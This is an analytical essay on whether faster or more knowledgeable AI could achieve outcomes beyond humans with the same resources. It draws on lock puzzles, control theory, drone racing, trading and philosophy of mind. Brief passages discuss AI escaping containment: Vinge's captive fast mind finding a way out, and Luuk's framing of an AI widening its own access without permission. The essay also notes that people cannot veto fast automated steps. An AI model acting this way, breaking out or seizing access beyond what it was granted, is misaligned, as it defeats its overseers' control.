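# Whether faster or more knowledgeable AI could do things humans cannot, given the same resources

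## What it means for an action to be available

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence that far exceeds that of the most gifted people in almost every field. Many arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) claim that such a system could do things that people with the same tools, money and materials never could, usually because it would think faster or understand more. If that is true, human experience is a poor guide to what an AI could do with a modest laboratory or an ordinary internet connection. Otherwise, the main concern is how much equipment and access people give it.

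The claim is hard to assess as it stands because "could" can mean anything from physically possible to reliably achievable. It is physically possible for a toddler to type the formula of a new antibiotic by accident, but that sense of "could" is too loose to be useful here. A checkable version of the claim has to name an agent, a stock of resources and a deadline. Let A(agent, R, T) be the set of outcomes that the agent can reliably bring about by deadline T, starting from resources R. An outcome in that set is an *available action* for that agent.

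"Reliably" needs a numerical threshold, say 95 successes in 100 attempts. The exact number matters less than using the same threshold for humans and AI. Comparing an AI's best run out of a thousand with one expert's ordinary afternoon of work favors the AI.

The choice of humans matters even more. The comparison group may be one unaided person, an organised group, or a group with modern tools, which by now include other AI systems. That gives three claims of rising strength:

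1. The one-person claim: A(AI, R, T) contains an outcome that is missing from A(one unaided person, R, T).
2. The group claim: A(AI, R, T) contains an outcome that is missing from A(the best organised group, R, T).
3. The unlimited-time claim: A(AI, R, T) contains an outcome that is missing from A(any group, R, T′), however late the deadline T′.

The ordering depends on two conventions. First, a group may give the whole job to its best member, so it never does worse than one person. Second, outcomes don't include deadlines. An outcome can be "the lock is open" but not "the lock is open by noon", because people with unlimited time would fail at the latter just by being late, which would make the unlimited-time claim trivially true.

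The one-person claim is already true. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, can take in several books in seconds. No unaided person can do that. The disagreement is about the other two claims.

### A lock with a six-digit code

Trying all one million codes on a keypad lock that needs 5 seconds for each attempt takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. One hour allows 720 attempts, which gives a 0.07% chance of success. Someone who correctly guesses that the owner chose a date from the last century has only about 36,500 codes to try, which takes about two days, and someone who knows the code can open the lock in 5 seconds.

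| What the person has to go on | Codes left to try | Time to try them all | Chance within one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 58 days | 0.07% |
| A correct guess that the code is a date | about 36,500 | 2 days | 2% |
| Wear on six keys, each used once in the code | 720 | 1 hour | 100% |
| The code | 1 | 5 seconds | 100% |

(The worn keys come out so neatly because six different digits have exactly 720 orders.)

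Everyone in the table has the same fingers, the same keypad and the same hour. They differ only in the information they have or what they infer from it, and that difference is enough to make opening the lock within an hour an available action.

Thinking faster doesn't help an agent that is simply entering codes. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience each attempt as well over an hour of waiting, and it would still get 720 attempts. Speed helps only when there is something to think about. In that hour, the same mind could do the equivalent of six weeks of thinking, and if it had the owner's letters, it might work out which anniversary the owner is fond of. If the code is random and there are no clues, the extra thinking leaves the chance of finding it at 0.07%.

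The guess that the code is a date can also be wrong. Someone who gives that guess even odds has about a 1% chance of finding the code in the first hour, and if the code is random, trying every date wastes two days.

### Knowing which action to take

AI researchers met this problem when they tried to write programs that make plans. In *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, Robert C. Moore (1980) complained that planning programs were typically built on the assumption that an agent can achieve a goal if it is physically able to perform an action that would achieve it. Any able-bodied person can physically turn a safe's dial to the numbers of its combination, but it would be misleading to conclude that any able-bodied person can open the safe. Moore argued that to use an action to reach a goal, an agent must know which action it is.

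Moore also described how an agent can get the missing knowledge. A person who does not know the combination but has it on a piece of paper can read the paper and then dial, so this two-step plan is available to them. An agent can also run a test, such as using litmus paper to find out whether a solution is acid. This works if the agent knows how the colour depends on the acidity, knows that the paper has been in the solution, and sees the colour. Entering a wrong code on the keypad is the same kind of test, but it rules out only one code in a million.

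Logicians later made the requirement exact. In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes imagine a robber in a bank vault whose door shuts and locks him in if he types a wrong code. One rule always opens the safe: if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001; and so on. The rule is mathematically valid, but the robber cannot follow it because the vault looks the same to him whatever the code is. A *uniform strategy* is a rule that prescribes the same move in situations the player cannot tell apart. *Uniform Strategies* (2012) states that strategies that are not uniform are not "playable".

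Uniformity alone is too weak a requirement. Suppose the banker has set the code to 23087. The strategy "Type 23087, whatever happens" is uniform and works, and the robber knows that some strategy of this sort works. He still cannot open the safe, because he does not know which one. Logicians say that he knows *de dicto* that a winning strategy exists, without knowing *de re* of any particular strategy that it wins. Jamroga and Ågotnes therefore require a single strategy that succeeds in every situation the agent cannot rule out, rather than a possibly different strategy for each situation.

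Trying every code in order passes this stricter condition. The instruction "Type 000000, then 000001, and so on" works whatever the code is, and a person can follow it without knowing the code. So opening the six-digit lock is available to someone who knows nothing about the code if they have 58 days, but not if they have an hour. In the robber's vault, where a single mistake ends the attempt, no amount of time is enough, because extra time can substitute for knowledge only when the agent can keep trying after an error.

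To be sure of success, an agent must also keep track of what it has tried. *Uniform Strategies* stresses how much a player with partial information depends on remembering the play so far. Someone who forgets each code after entering it, and so guesses at random every time, has only a 63% chance of finding the right one within 58 days, while someone who searches methodically is certain to find it.

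*Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) later combined uniform strategies with limits on resources, in a framework that closely resembles A(agent, R, T). Without such limits, no algorithm can decide in general whether a team of more than three players with partial information and perfect memory has a winning strategy. The question becomes decidable when the model includes a resource that only runs down, as time does. This is mildly encouraging for the study of sets of available actions, at least in small models of the world.

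Philosophers have addressed the same question by analysing the word "can". Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, describes Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know its combination. She can open it *effectively*, because she can dial the right ten digits, and doing so amounts to opening it. But she cannot open it *transparently*, because she does not know which of the intentions she could form would lead to the safe being opened. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, base their account of ability on a "practically available action", one that would bring about the result if the agent tried it.

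An action belongs to A(agent, R, T) only if the agent has what Schwarz calls the transparent kind of ability to do it, and can do it reliably. Schwarz observes that people who say Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds mean only that he can do something that amounts to it. If reliability means succeeding 95 times in 100, Bolt's world record is not in his set. A strict standard would exclude much of human achievement, including many discoveries that people made once and by luck. It would also shrink the AI's set, as long as the same standard applies to both.

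The knowledge requirement also affects what counts as an "organised" group. Imagine six people who each know one digit of the code and its place. If they can talk, they can open the lock in 5 seconds. Otherwise none of them can open it, even though together they know the whole code. Jamroga and Ågotnes draw this contrast with a gang of robbers. They also give the example of a company that can carry out a plan only its consultants were able to work out. Similarly, an AI without hands can make an action available to people who follow its advice.

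### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter summarised by the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any present group, and it does best on work that splits into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, but is not necessarily faster at the things they can do. Bostrom compared this difference in quality to the gap between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental capacity.

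The three forms help with different jobs. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, as *Superintelligence 5* notes, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. A crowd doesn't help at the lock either, because there is only one keypad. By Bostrom's figures, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons, but even a mind with that full speed advantage would get only 720 attempts an hour. The person who notices the worn keys has a very small advantage in quality.

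Bostrom calls what a system can do as it is its *direct reach*, and what it can do after first building better tools or minds its *indirect reach*. The three forms differ in direct reach, but Bostrom thinks their indirect reach is the same because any of them could eventually build the others. Building a better mind takes time and computers, so the indirect route adds to A(agent, R, T) only when T is long enough and R is large enough. A very fast mind with a year to spare may be able to design a deeper one, but with only an hour left to open the lock, it probably has to rely on the abilities it already has.

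### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Bostrom's forms of superintelligence describe minds, but not what those minds have read or what other people let them access. Arguments about AI often confuse these with intelligence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) defines each separately.

Luuk defines knowledge as everything relevant that the system can read with its initial access. This excludes anything it could learn only by running an experiment, or only by hacking or coercing its way to new permissions. Control is the set of actions that the system is permitted and physically able to carry out.

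Luuk compares the intelligence of two systems with knowledge and computing budget held equal. Each system receives a task and proposes *k* hypotheses in order of preference, and an agreed test then accepts or rejects each one. The score is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the test accepts } h_i\}$$

where *h*ᵢ is the hypothesis in place *i*, the weights *w*ᵢ never increase down the list, and *W* is their sum. A success near the top therefore counts for at least as much as one further down. The system with the higher average score over many tasks is the more intelligent one in that field.

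In the lock example, the hypotheses are possible codes, and entering a code on the keypad tests it. If two people have the same bundle of letters, the one who puts the right anniversary near the top of the list of codes to try is more intelligent in Luuk's sense. If one of them also has the owner's diary with the code in it, that person has more knowledge but may not be more intelligent. If a guard will let only one of them near the door, they differ in control.

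This clears up an ambiguity in "the same resources". If R includes everything the agent knows, then a more knowledgeable AI has more resources by definition, so we can't say that its knowledge lets it do more with the same resources. It seems better to list knowledge separately and state each time whether both sides share it. Luuk's definition leaves out speed, so two systems that use the same budget to produce the same list score the same, even if one takes a second and the other a week. The definition also assumes equal computing budgets, which is hard to check when one system is a human brain.

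Luuk combines scores between 0 and 1 for intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) in an expression the paper calls the competence circuit, IKC + KC + C. Its three terms describe three ways an agent can affect the world. The agent can work out something new and act on it (IKC), such as inferring the lock's code and entering it. It can act on a known recipe (KC), such as entering a code it already has. Or it can rely on control alone (C), like an owner with the authority to have the door removed. Every term contains C, so an agent with no control has no effect, however intelligent it is. The expression is schematic. Luuk built it to satisfy a few plausible conditions, and nobody has measured it. Luuk also derives a limit on how much intelligence can speed up discovery when every test takes time, and checks the limit by simulation.

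In one supporting argument, Luuk says that Archimedes had a mind comparable to Einstein's but no chance of finding relativity, because he lacked the observations and mathematics that came later. That seems right about Archimedes. He could not have worked out the results of the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light by thought alone. But algebraic notation and calculus are products of thought, and a sufficiently better mind in Syracuse might have produced them.

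Luuk's definition of control covers only permitted actions, but in most stories about dangerous AI the system acts without permission. Luuk handles this by treating a break-in as an increase in control. In A(agent, R, T), then, the agent's initial control is part of its starting resources R. It does not cap what the agent can bring about, because the agent may be able to widen its own access well before the deadline.

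### A yardstick for superintelligence

To define artificial superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Google DeepMind, had to consider which humans to compare it with. Human performance is not fixed, since people can do more with better tools. In the extreme case, humans could reach superintelligent performance on any task by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. This is Bostrom's indirect reach applied to people, and it would make the unlimited-time claim trivially false, at least if people can build such a system from the resources they start with.

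Genewein and colleagues limit the human side of the comparison so that the humans cannot match a superintelligence by building one first. A superintelligence must, at the least, reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. It must also do the work in less time, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. Even ten thousand experts would put in 100,000 years of work, about the effort of an entire research field, but Genewein and colleagues judge that this would not be enough to build a superintelligence with the tools of 2010. The system has to outperform the experts on virtually all tasks, so a program that excels only at the board game Go does not qualify. They also considered a stricter definition, under which adding a large group of humans to the system would make virtually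 no difference to its performance. They decided against it, partly because it could lead people to forget that humans are still needed to get results from the system that humans find worthwhile.

The yardstick compares A(AI, its own hardware, one year) with A(tens of thousands of experts, the technology of 2010, ten years). It resembles the group claim, but the two sides have unequal resources. A system could meet this yardstick and still have no advantage over a present-day team with present-day tools, including AI. The yardstick also requires far more breadth than the group claim, which needs only one outcome that the group cannot reach.

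"Outperforms" is also a matter of degree. A system that designs lighter bridges than the experts do has outperformed them at something they can also do. Setting a threshold, such as a bridge under a certain weight that carries a certain load, can turn that margin into a difference in available actions. It is therefore easy to find some outcome that the AI can reach and the group cannot, so the group claim is worth arguing about only where something important depends on the threshold.

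## Tasks that must be done faster than people can react

A stick balanced on a fingertip falls within a second or two if left alone, whereas the keypad lock stays the same between attempts. Correcting the stick after it has leaned too far is useless. If speed alone ever makes an action possible, it should do so in tasks like this one.

### The shortest stick a person can balance

Balancing a stick is an example of feedback control, in which someone watches a system and corrects it when it drifts from where it should be. Each push comes after a delay τ, the time the person takes to see the lean and respond. The push therefore corrects the lean as it was τ seconds ago, but the stick has kept falling since then. Short sticks fall faster than long ones, so for any delay there should be a length below which the correction always comes too late.

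Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, work this out for a uniform stick whose lower end stands on a moving cart. For a small angle φ from the vertical, the motion is

$$\ddot\varphi(t) = a\,\varphi(t) - p\,\varphi(t-\tau) - d\,\dot\varphi(t-\tau), \qquad a = \frac{3g}{2L}$$

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *L* the length of the stick. The first term on the right is gravity, which tips the stick faster the further it leans. The other two are corrections, one in proportion to the lean and one in proportion to the speed of the lean, both τ seconds out of date. Whoever balances the stick can choose the strengths *p* and *d*. If the corrections are too weak, gravity wins. If they are too strong, the hand goes on pushing a stick that has already come upright, and the swings get wider. The range of strengths that work shrinks as the stick gets shorter, and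 it vanishes at

$$L_{\text{crit}} = \tfrac{3}{4}\, g\, \tau^2$$

Without correction, the lean grows like e^(√a·t). At the critical length, it grows about fourfold during one delay, or two doublings. So a controller of this kind can cope as long as a small lean doubles no more than about twice before the correction takes effect.

The 27 people whom Kovacs and colleagues tested took 0.227 seconds on average to press a button when a light flashed. They took about 0.27 seconds to start correcting a simulated stick after it had vanished from the screen and come back. Other researchers have put the delay in real fingertip balancing at 0.08 to 0.22 seconds, according to *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart*. Because the delay enters as a square, these differences matter a good deal:

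| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Shortest stick in theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | an assumed fast machine | 0.7 mm |
| 0.08 s | lowest estimate for a person | 5 cm |
| 0.23 s | pressing a button at a flash | 39 cm |
| 0.27 s | correcting a stick on a screen | 54 cm |

To test the formula, Kovacs and colleagues had the same 27 people balance simulated sticks with a computer mouse, and delayed the simulation's response in steps of 0.05 seconds. A length counted as manageable if the person kept the stick within 20 degrees of upright for 20 seconds in at least one of five tries. The shortest manageable length grew roughly with the square of the total delay, as the formula predicts, but everyone needed a longer stick than the formula gives. Imprecision is a likely reason. In one worked example, allowing for a 10% error in the strength of the correction raises the calculated minimum length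 from 0.71 to 1.67 metres, so someone who corrects more precisely can balance a shorter stick without reacting faster.

Results with real sticks roughly agree with this. *Noise and Financial Stylized Facts* describes an experiment in which six people practised balancing sticks 39 and 62 cm long. After two hours of training, the experimenters excluded three of them because they failed to balance a stick for more than 20 seconds.

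The formula assumes a balancer that reacts only to what it saw τ seconds ago, so it doesn't limit every possible balancer. With weeks or years of practice, people learn to predict how their own movements will affect the stick, which makes up for some of the delay. But prediction doesn't help with an unexpected gust of wind. Where people look also matters. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) reports that balancing a stick while looking at a low point on it is much harder than balancing a shorter stick while looking at its tip.

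### Aircraft that a pilot cannot hold steady

Engineers sometimes deliberately build machines that, like a short stick balanced on end, lose balance too quickly for a person to correct. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) describes the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings. An aircraft is unstable if its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity, because any small rise of the nose then adds lift that raises the nose further. A tail that pushes downwards can prevent this, but it reduces lift and adds weight. The X-29's designers wanted it to be slightly unstable at supersonic speeds. Lift acts further forward below the speed of sound, so the aircraft was violently unstable at those speeds.

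At worst, a disturbance to the X-29 grew like e^(6t), with *t* in seconds, so it doubled in about 0.12 seconds and quadrupled in 0.23 seconds. A uniform stick that falls at this rate is 41 cm long, and the shortest one that a person with a delay of 0.23 seconds could balance in theory is 39 cm. A flawless pilot might therefore just manage to control the X-29 in theory, but Stein judges that nobody can expect a pilot to do it without automatic help, "at least for very long". The Wright brothers flew their aeroplane by hand even though it was unstable too. Whether a pilot can control an unstable aircraft depends on how fast the disturbance grows compared with the pilot's delay.

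Stein explains the difficulty with a result by the engineer Hendrik Bode. Feedback that weakens some disturbances must strengthen others, and in an unstable system the losses outweigh the gains. Suppose that a system diverges at rate *p* and its controller works well only up to some frequency Ω. If the controller spreads the damage evenly over that range, it still amplifies disturbances by a factor of

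$$e^{\pi p/\Omega}$$

Stein takes Ω to be about 10 to 15 radians per second for a person and 40 for the X-29's hardware. With *p* = 6, the factor is between 3.5 and 6.6 for a pilot and 1.6 for the hardware. (Stein's own figure for the aircraft is 1.75, because its controller also had to suppress slow disturbances.)

The X-29's computers updated its control surfaces 80 times a second, which was barely enough. The aircraft's safety margins fell short of the usual military standard, and it flew only because the authorities relaxed the rules. Stein attributes the limit of 40 to the computers' sampling rate and to the fuselage, which begins to bend at about that frequency. A much faster computer would have removed only the first obstacle. The 0.7 mm stick in the table may also be unrealistic, because the calculation ignores how quickly a real motor can move.

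### Racing against human pilots

Drone racing is a fast task that both people and machines attempt. Human pilots steer through a course of gates using video from a camera on the drone. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports races between an autonomous drone called Swift and three champion pilots. Swift won 15 of 25 races, and its fastest time beat the best human time by half a second. It responded to its sensors in about 0.04 seconds, while expert pilots take about 0.22. By the stick formula, those delays correspond to sticks of 1.2 cm and 36 cm. In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi.

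But the pilots who raced Swift flew the same course and won ten of the races, so both sides could complete it. For Swift to do something the pilots cannot, the task must be to finish within a time that no pilot can reach. Swift's advantage also may not have come from reaction time alone. Kaufmann and colleagues suspected that Swift also optimised its path over a longer timescale than the pilots did.

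### Trading within a second

On a stock exchange, how fast a trader must act depends on how fast the other traders are. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) mentions a transatlantic cable meant to save traders 5 milliseconds, and a chip that prepares a trade in 740 nanoseconds. It compares these times with the roughly 650 milliseconds a chess grandmaster needs just to realise that her king is in checkmate. In many activities, a person needs about a second to notice something and physically react.

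Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for extreme events too short for people to respond to. An event counted if the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 of these, about a dozen per trading day. Shorter events were far more common, and the distribution of event sizes changed below about one second. They concluded that people stop taking part in the market at that timescale and only machines remain. The journal version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), describes this as humans losing "the ability to intervene in real time".

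They argue that very fast algorithms have to be simple, which limits the number of different strategies, so many algorithms end up trading the same way at once. Later data suggest another cause. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) counted 526 such events among 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. (American Airlines alone had 444 of the 2021 events on a single day, during a short squeeze.) They think the main cause is a momentary shortage of standing orders, which lets an ordinary trade move the price a long way. In 2007 and 2008, 60% of the events were each set off by a single large order. If they are right, it hardly matters whether a human or an algorithm placed the order. Still, it seems that nobody can step in before the event is over.

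Counts like these show what people can't prevent more than what machines can do, because an unintended price jump isn't an action anyone can choose to take. Buying just before the price rises is a clearer example of such an action. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, studied a market in futures on the S&P 500 share index and found that in the seconds after high-frequency traders bought more than they sold, prices rose and stayed higher for the next 20 seconds. One explanation is that these traders accept offers that slower traders have not yet had time to update. An unaided person has practically no chance of doing that reliably.

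The market that Kirilenko and colleagues studied also had a famous crash, which staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, describe in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing orders to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. More than 20,000 trades in individual shares were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

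The timing of this crash doesn't quite fit its frequent use as an example of machines outrunning their owners, because the sell program ran for 13 minutes before prices turned, which was ample time for someone to switch it off. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was already recovering. Another automatic rule halted the fall by pausing trading in the futures for five seconds at 2:45:28. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel their orders. The people who wrote that rule therefore did intervene in the crash, through a decision they had made long before it started.

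### People built the controllers

One objection to all these examples is that people made the machines. Engineers designed the X-29's control system, researchers trained Swift, and trading firms bought the cable and the chip. If the comparison group may use modern tools, it can fly the X-29 steadily too. The examples then support only the one-person claim, which was already true. The X-29 also shows that reacting this fast can take little intelligence, because its 1980s computers had no understanding of flying.

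The objection holds only if the tools are ready in time. Designing a flight controller takes years, and the stick falls to the floor in a second or two. If a fast problem comes up that nobody has prepared for, a group that has to write a controller first will miss the deadline, while a fast system that can work out an unfamiliar problem as it unfolds might meet it. None of the machines above does this to any great extent, so the case for the group claim here depends on an ability that these examples don't demonstrate.

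Another reply is that people who hand over a fast task give up the chance to veto its individual steps, because they can't react before each step happens. The X-29's computers make about 18 adjustments in the 0.23 seconds a pilot takes to react, so a pilot can land the aircraft, but nobody could approve each adjustment first. This doesn't rescue the group claim, because the aircraft lands without those approvals. But it does mean that people have to make all their judgments in advance and have no say in anything they failed to foresee.

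Stein gives an example of how that can go wrong. In 1989, a prototype of the Swedish Gripen, a fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing. Press reports at the time suggested that the control program had become unstable when the control surfaces could not move as fast as it commanded, and that none of the control hardware had broken. The pilot survived, but he could not have taken over and flown the aircraft by hand.

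How much it matters that people cannot veto an action in time depends on whether there is a safe way to stop. An exchange can suspend trading for five seconds with little loss. But with an aircraft like the X-29, as Stein puts it, "if the controller fails, you eject or you die". It also depends on what kind of system performs the task. Engineers can study a fixed control program for months before the first flight, which is much harder with an AI system that chooses its own steps as it goes.

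### How few such tasks there are

A task is beyond an unaided person purely because of reaction time only if it meets four conditions. The situation must get out of hand within a second or so. The right response must depend on something that happens within that second, since otherwise people could decide on it beforehand. The equipment must be able to move that fast. Finally, there must be no way to slow the task down, and this condition is hard to meet because there usually is one. Someone balancing a stick can pick a longer one, which falls more slowly, and aircraft designers can choose a more stable design. Stein thought it unlikely that later aircraft would be as unstable as the X-29, and neither of the big American airliner manufacturers expected to build unstable passenger aircraft in the near future.

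The tasks limited by human reaction time are balancing, steering, catching, and beating others to a trade. Developing a drug or persuading someone takes far longer than a second, so reaction time isn't what keeps people from doing it. Work done entirely on a computer is a partial exception, because each step can be very short.

More tasks require this speed as people put fast machines in charge of more things, since each machine then has to keep up with the others. Johnson and colleagues expect that the shift they saw in the markets could occur in other systems that run near the limits of human reaction time, and Gizmodo's *A new digital ecology is evolving, and humans are being left behind* raises the possibility of the same shift in high-tech warfare. War would be worse than trading in one respect, because there is no exchange that can impose a five-second pause on both sides.

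More tasks belong in this class if we also count the time institutions take to respond. Suppose an outbreak of disease doubles every three days and a health ministry needs two weeks to respond. The outbreak will be about 25 times larger when the response begins, whereas it would be only about a quarter larger if the ministry responded within a day. The outbreak grows slowly enough for a person to react but too fast for the ministry, and required approvals add to the delay. A faster thinker could shorten the time spent on analysis and meetings, but not the time trucks take to deliver the vaccine.

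## Whether more time or more people could match a better mind

A pilot cannot steady an aircraft like the X-29 by hand because each correction comes too late. The unlimited-time claim, by contrast, is about outcomes that people could not reach even with unlimited time. If such outcomes exist, no research programme, however large or long, could show people everything a smarter machine might do. Otherwise, an AI can only do sooner, or with less help, what people could also have done.

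### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks people can come to understand anything that any other mind can. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he divides his argument into two parts, one about hardware and one about software.

The hardware half rests on a result from the theory of computing. A machine is *universal* if it can carry out every computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Very simple machines meet this standard, and so does a person with a pencil, plenty of paper and a list of instructions. People can therefore run any program that an AI can, and their hardware differs only in speed and memory. Deutsch adds that people can make up both differences. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their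 own thinking.

The software half of the question is whether some concepts would stay beyond people even then. The astrophysicist Martin Rees believes they would, and that people might never grasp something extraterrestrials can, just as apes cannot grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that the extraterrestrials would need a special part of the brain that people lack. He argues that this part could only be a kind of computer that exchanges signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job.

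Patel objected that over a fifth of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they too could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, except for people with brain damage. He thinks the others lack the software, and compared them to an acquaintance who will never learn Mandarin because he will never want to enough. He also guesses that a human mind could run in an ape's brain, after intricate changes to its neurons.

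The ape example shows how much the claim depends on the words "in principle". An ape that someone has rewired neuron by neuron to hold a human mind is hardly an example of what apes can do. Similarly, people who match a superintelligence by adding its hardware to their own heads must first build a superintelligence, or something close to it, which is again Bostrom's indirect reach. Deutsch may be right that nothing is closed forever to people who can rebuild themselves, but that doesn't settle what people can do with the brains they have.

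### A trillion steps by hand

Deutsch himself mentions that people could not solve some problems within the age of the universe. Much smaller computations are also impractical by hand. A person doing one step a second, without sleep, would take about 31,700 years to finish a trillion steps, which a laptop doing a billion steps a second finishes in 17 minutes. A language model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, does roughly a trillion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word. A person could therefore work out a chatbot's answer with a pencil, but each word would take tens of thousands of years.

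If the work divides perfectly, a million people can do a trillion steps in 12 days. But if each person makes one mistake in 10,000 steps, they will make about 100 million mistakes. Having three people do every step and taking the majority answer still leaves up to 30,000 mistakes. With seven people on every step, the whole computation is correct more than 99% of the time, as long as their mistakes are independent. So an organised group can do reliable work with unreliable members, but it needs seven million people instead of one million to finish in 12 days.

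People also need to know which steps to carry out. Universality guarantees that a person can run the right program once they have it, just as the robber in the vault could type 23087 if he knew that was the code. With unlimited time, people could search for the program by writing out every possible program in order of length, running each one for longer and longer, and testing whatever came out. If a program that solves the problem exists and people can recognise a correct answer, this search eventually succeeds, so the unlimited-time claim is false for problems of this kind.

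No actual deadline is long enough for the search, though. About 10³⁰ programs are 100 bits long, the length of a dozen typed characters. Just listing them at a billion a second would take about 3,000 times the age of the universe.

The search also fails when people cannot test the answers. Suppose a negotiator has one meeting with a hostile general and must say the right thing. A committee could spend a thousand years preparing, but its members could not know when they had found the right words, and they could not try again after the meeting. A mind that understood the general better might succeed the first time. Cases like this seem the most promising for the unlimited-time claim, though given that long, the committee might also learn to understand generals.

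### Ideas that people may be unable to have

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, distinguished a mind that only thinks faster than people, which he called "weak superhumanity", from one that thinks better. If a captive mind thinks a million times faster than its keepers, it has about 19,000 years for every week of theirs, and Vinge had little doubt that it would find a way out. But he doubted that speed could make up for every difference between minds: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, a dog would live those thousand years in about nine hours, but it would probably still lack human insight.

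Vinge also wrote that a mind whose capacity stays the same would, after a few thousand years, look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. If he was right, a human-like mind running at high speed may stop having new ideas long before its time is up.

Deutsch could accept all this about the dog. On his account, animals run sophisticated programs but do not create explanations. A wolf chasing a rabbit through unfamiliar trees is doing something harder to program than telling a story by a campfire, yet no wolf can tell a story. He thinks people crossed a threshold that wolves did not, and that there is no further threshold to cross. He and Vinge therefore disagree about whether there is a second threshold above the human one, and the example of the dog cannot settle that.

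Philosophers call the possibility of such a threshold *cognitive closure*. Colin McGinn, who coined the term, thinks people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine. He argues that consciousness has a natural explanation that does not fit this pattern, so people will never find it. Noam Chomsky thinks it is obvious from biology that human cognition has limits. Jerry Fodor argued that any finite mind has a structure that rules out some thoughts, an argument that would also apply to an AI.

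Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, reply that these philosophers conflate two kinds of limit. People may be unable to form a correct theory of something, or they may form the theory but be unable to picture what it describes. Mathematicians can count the edges of a four-dimensional cube, though probably none of them can visualise one. Physicists cannot picture curved space-time as they can a falling apple, but satellite navigation depends on their equations for it. McGinn's evidence is largely that people feel bewildered when they think about the mind and the brain, which concerns what they can picture. A navigation system works whether or not its designers can picture space-time, so only the theory matters for what people can do.

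Boudry and colleagues also object that the arguments for closure are about a single brain without tools. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited 40,000 years ago and concluded that humans, being adapted to slow speeds and low gravity, would never understand relativity. The aliens would have been wrong, because people developed mathematics, writing and scientific institutions even though their brains hardly changed. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of how physicists found the Higgs boson, although the physicists do collectively. Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to make each step harder than the last rather than stop progress outright. They conclude that anyone who calls a problem permanently closed must show that no combination of tools, including future ones, would help.

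People's past successes in solving mysteries are weaker evidence than they look that more time or more people could match a better mind, because they cannot include a mystery that people are unable to notice. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute worries that there may be such mysteries in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot understand the answers physicists have found, but it also has no notion of a question. People may lack something equally basic. Wolpert says that writing, mathematics and computers have greatly enlarged the abilities people already had, but that it is not clear they have added any new kind of ability. He finds it suspicious that all human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols, which is also the form of human language.

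Some of Wolpert's supporting arguments are weak. He argues statistically that because every other species whose understanding people can assess falls short of a full grasp of physical reality, humans very probably do too. The same reasoning would predict that humans cannot do algebra. He also uses hierarchies of idealised computers, in which each level can solve problems that the level below cannot, however anyone programs it. But a machine can move up a level only with an "oracle", a device that instantly answers questions the machine cannot answer in practice, or can never answer. Nobody knows how to build one. An AI on ordinary chips is on the same level as a person with paper, so the hierarchies don't separate the two. Wolpert eventually sets such results aside as beside his main point, since people can at least describe them.

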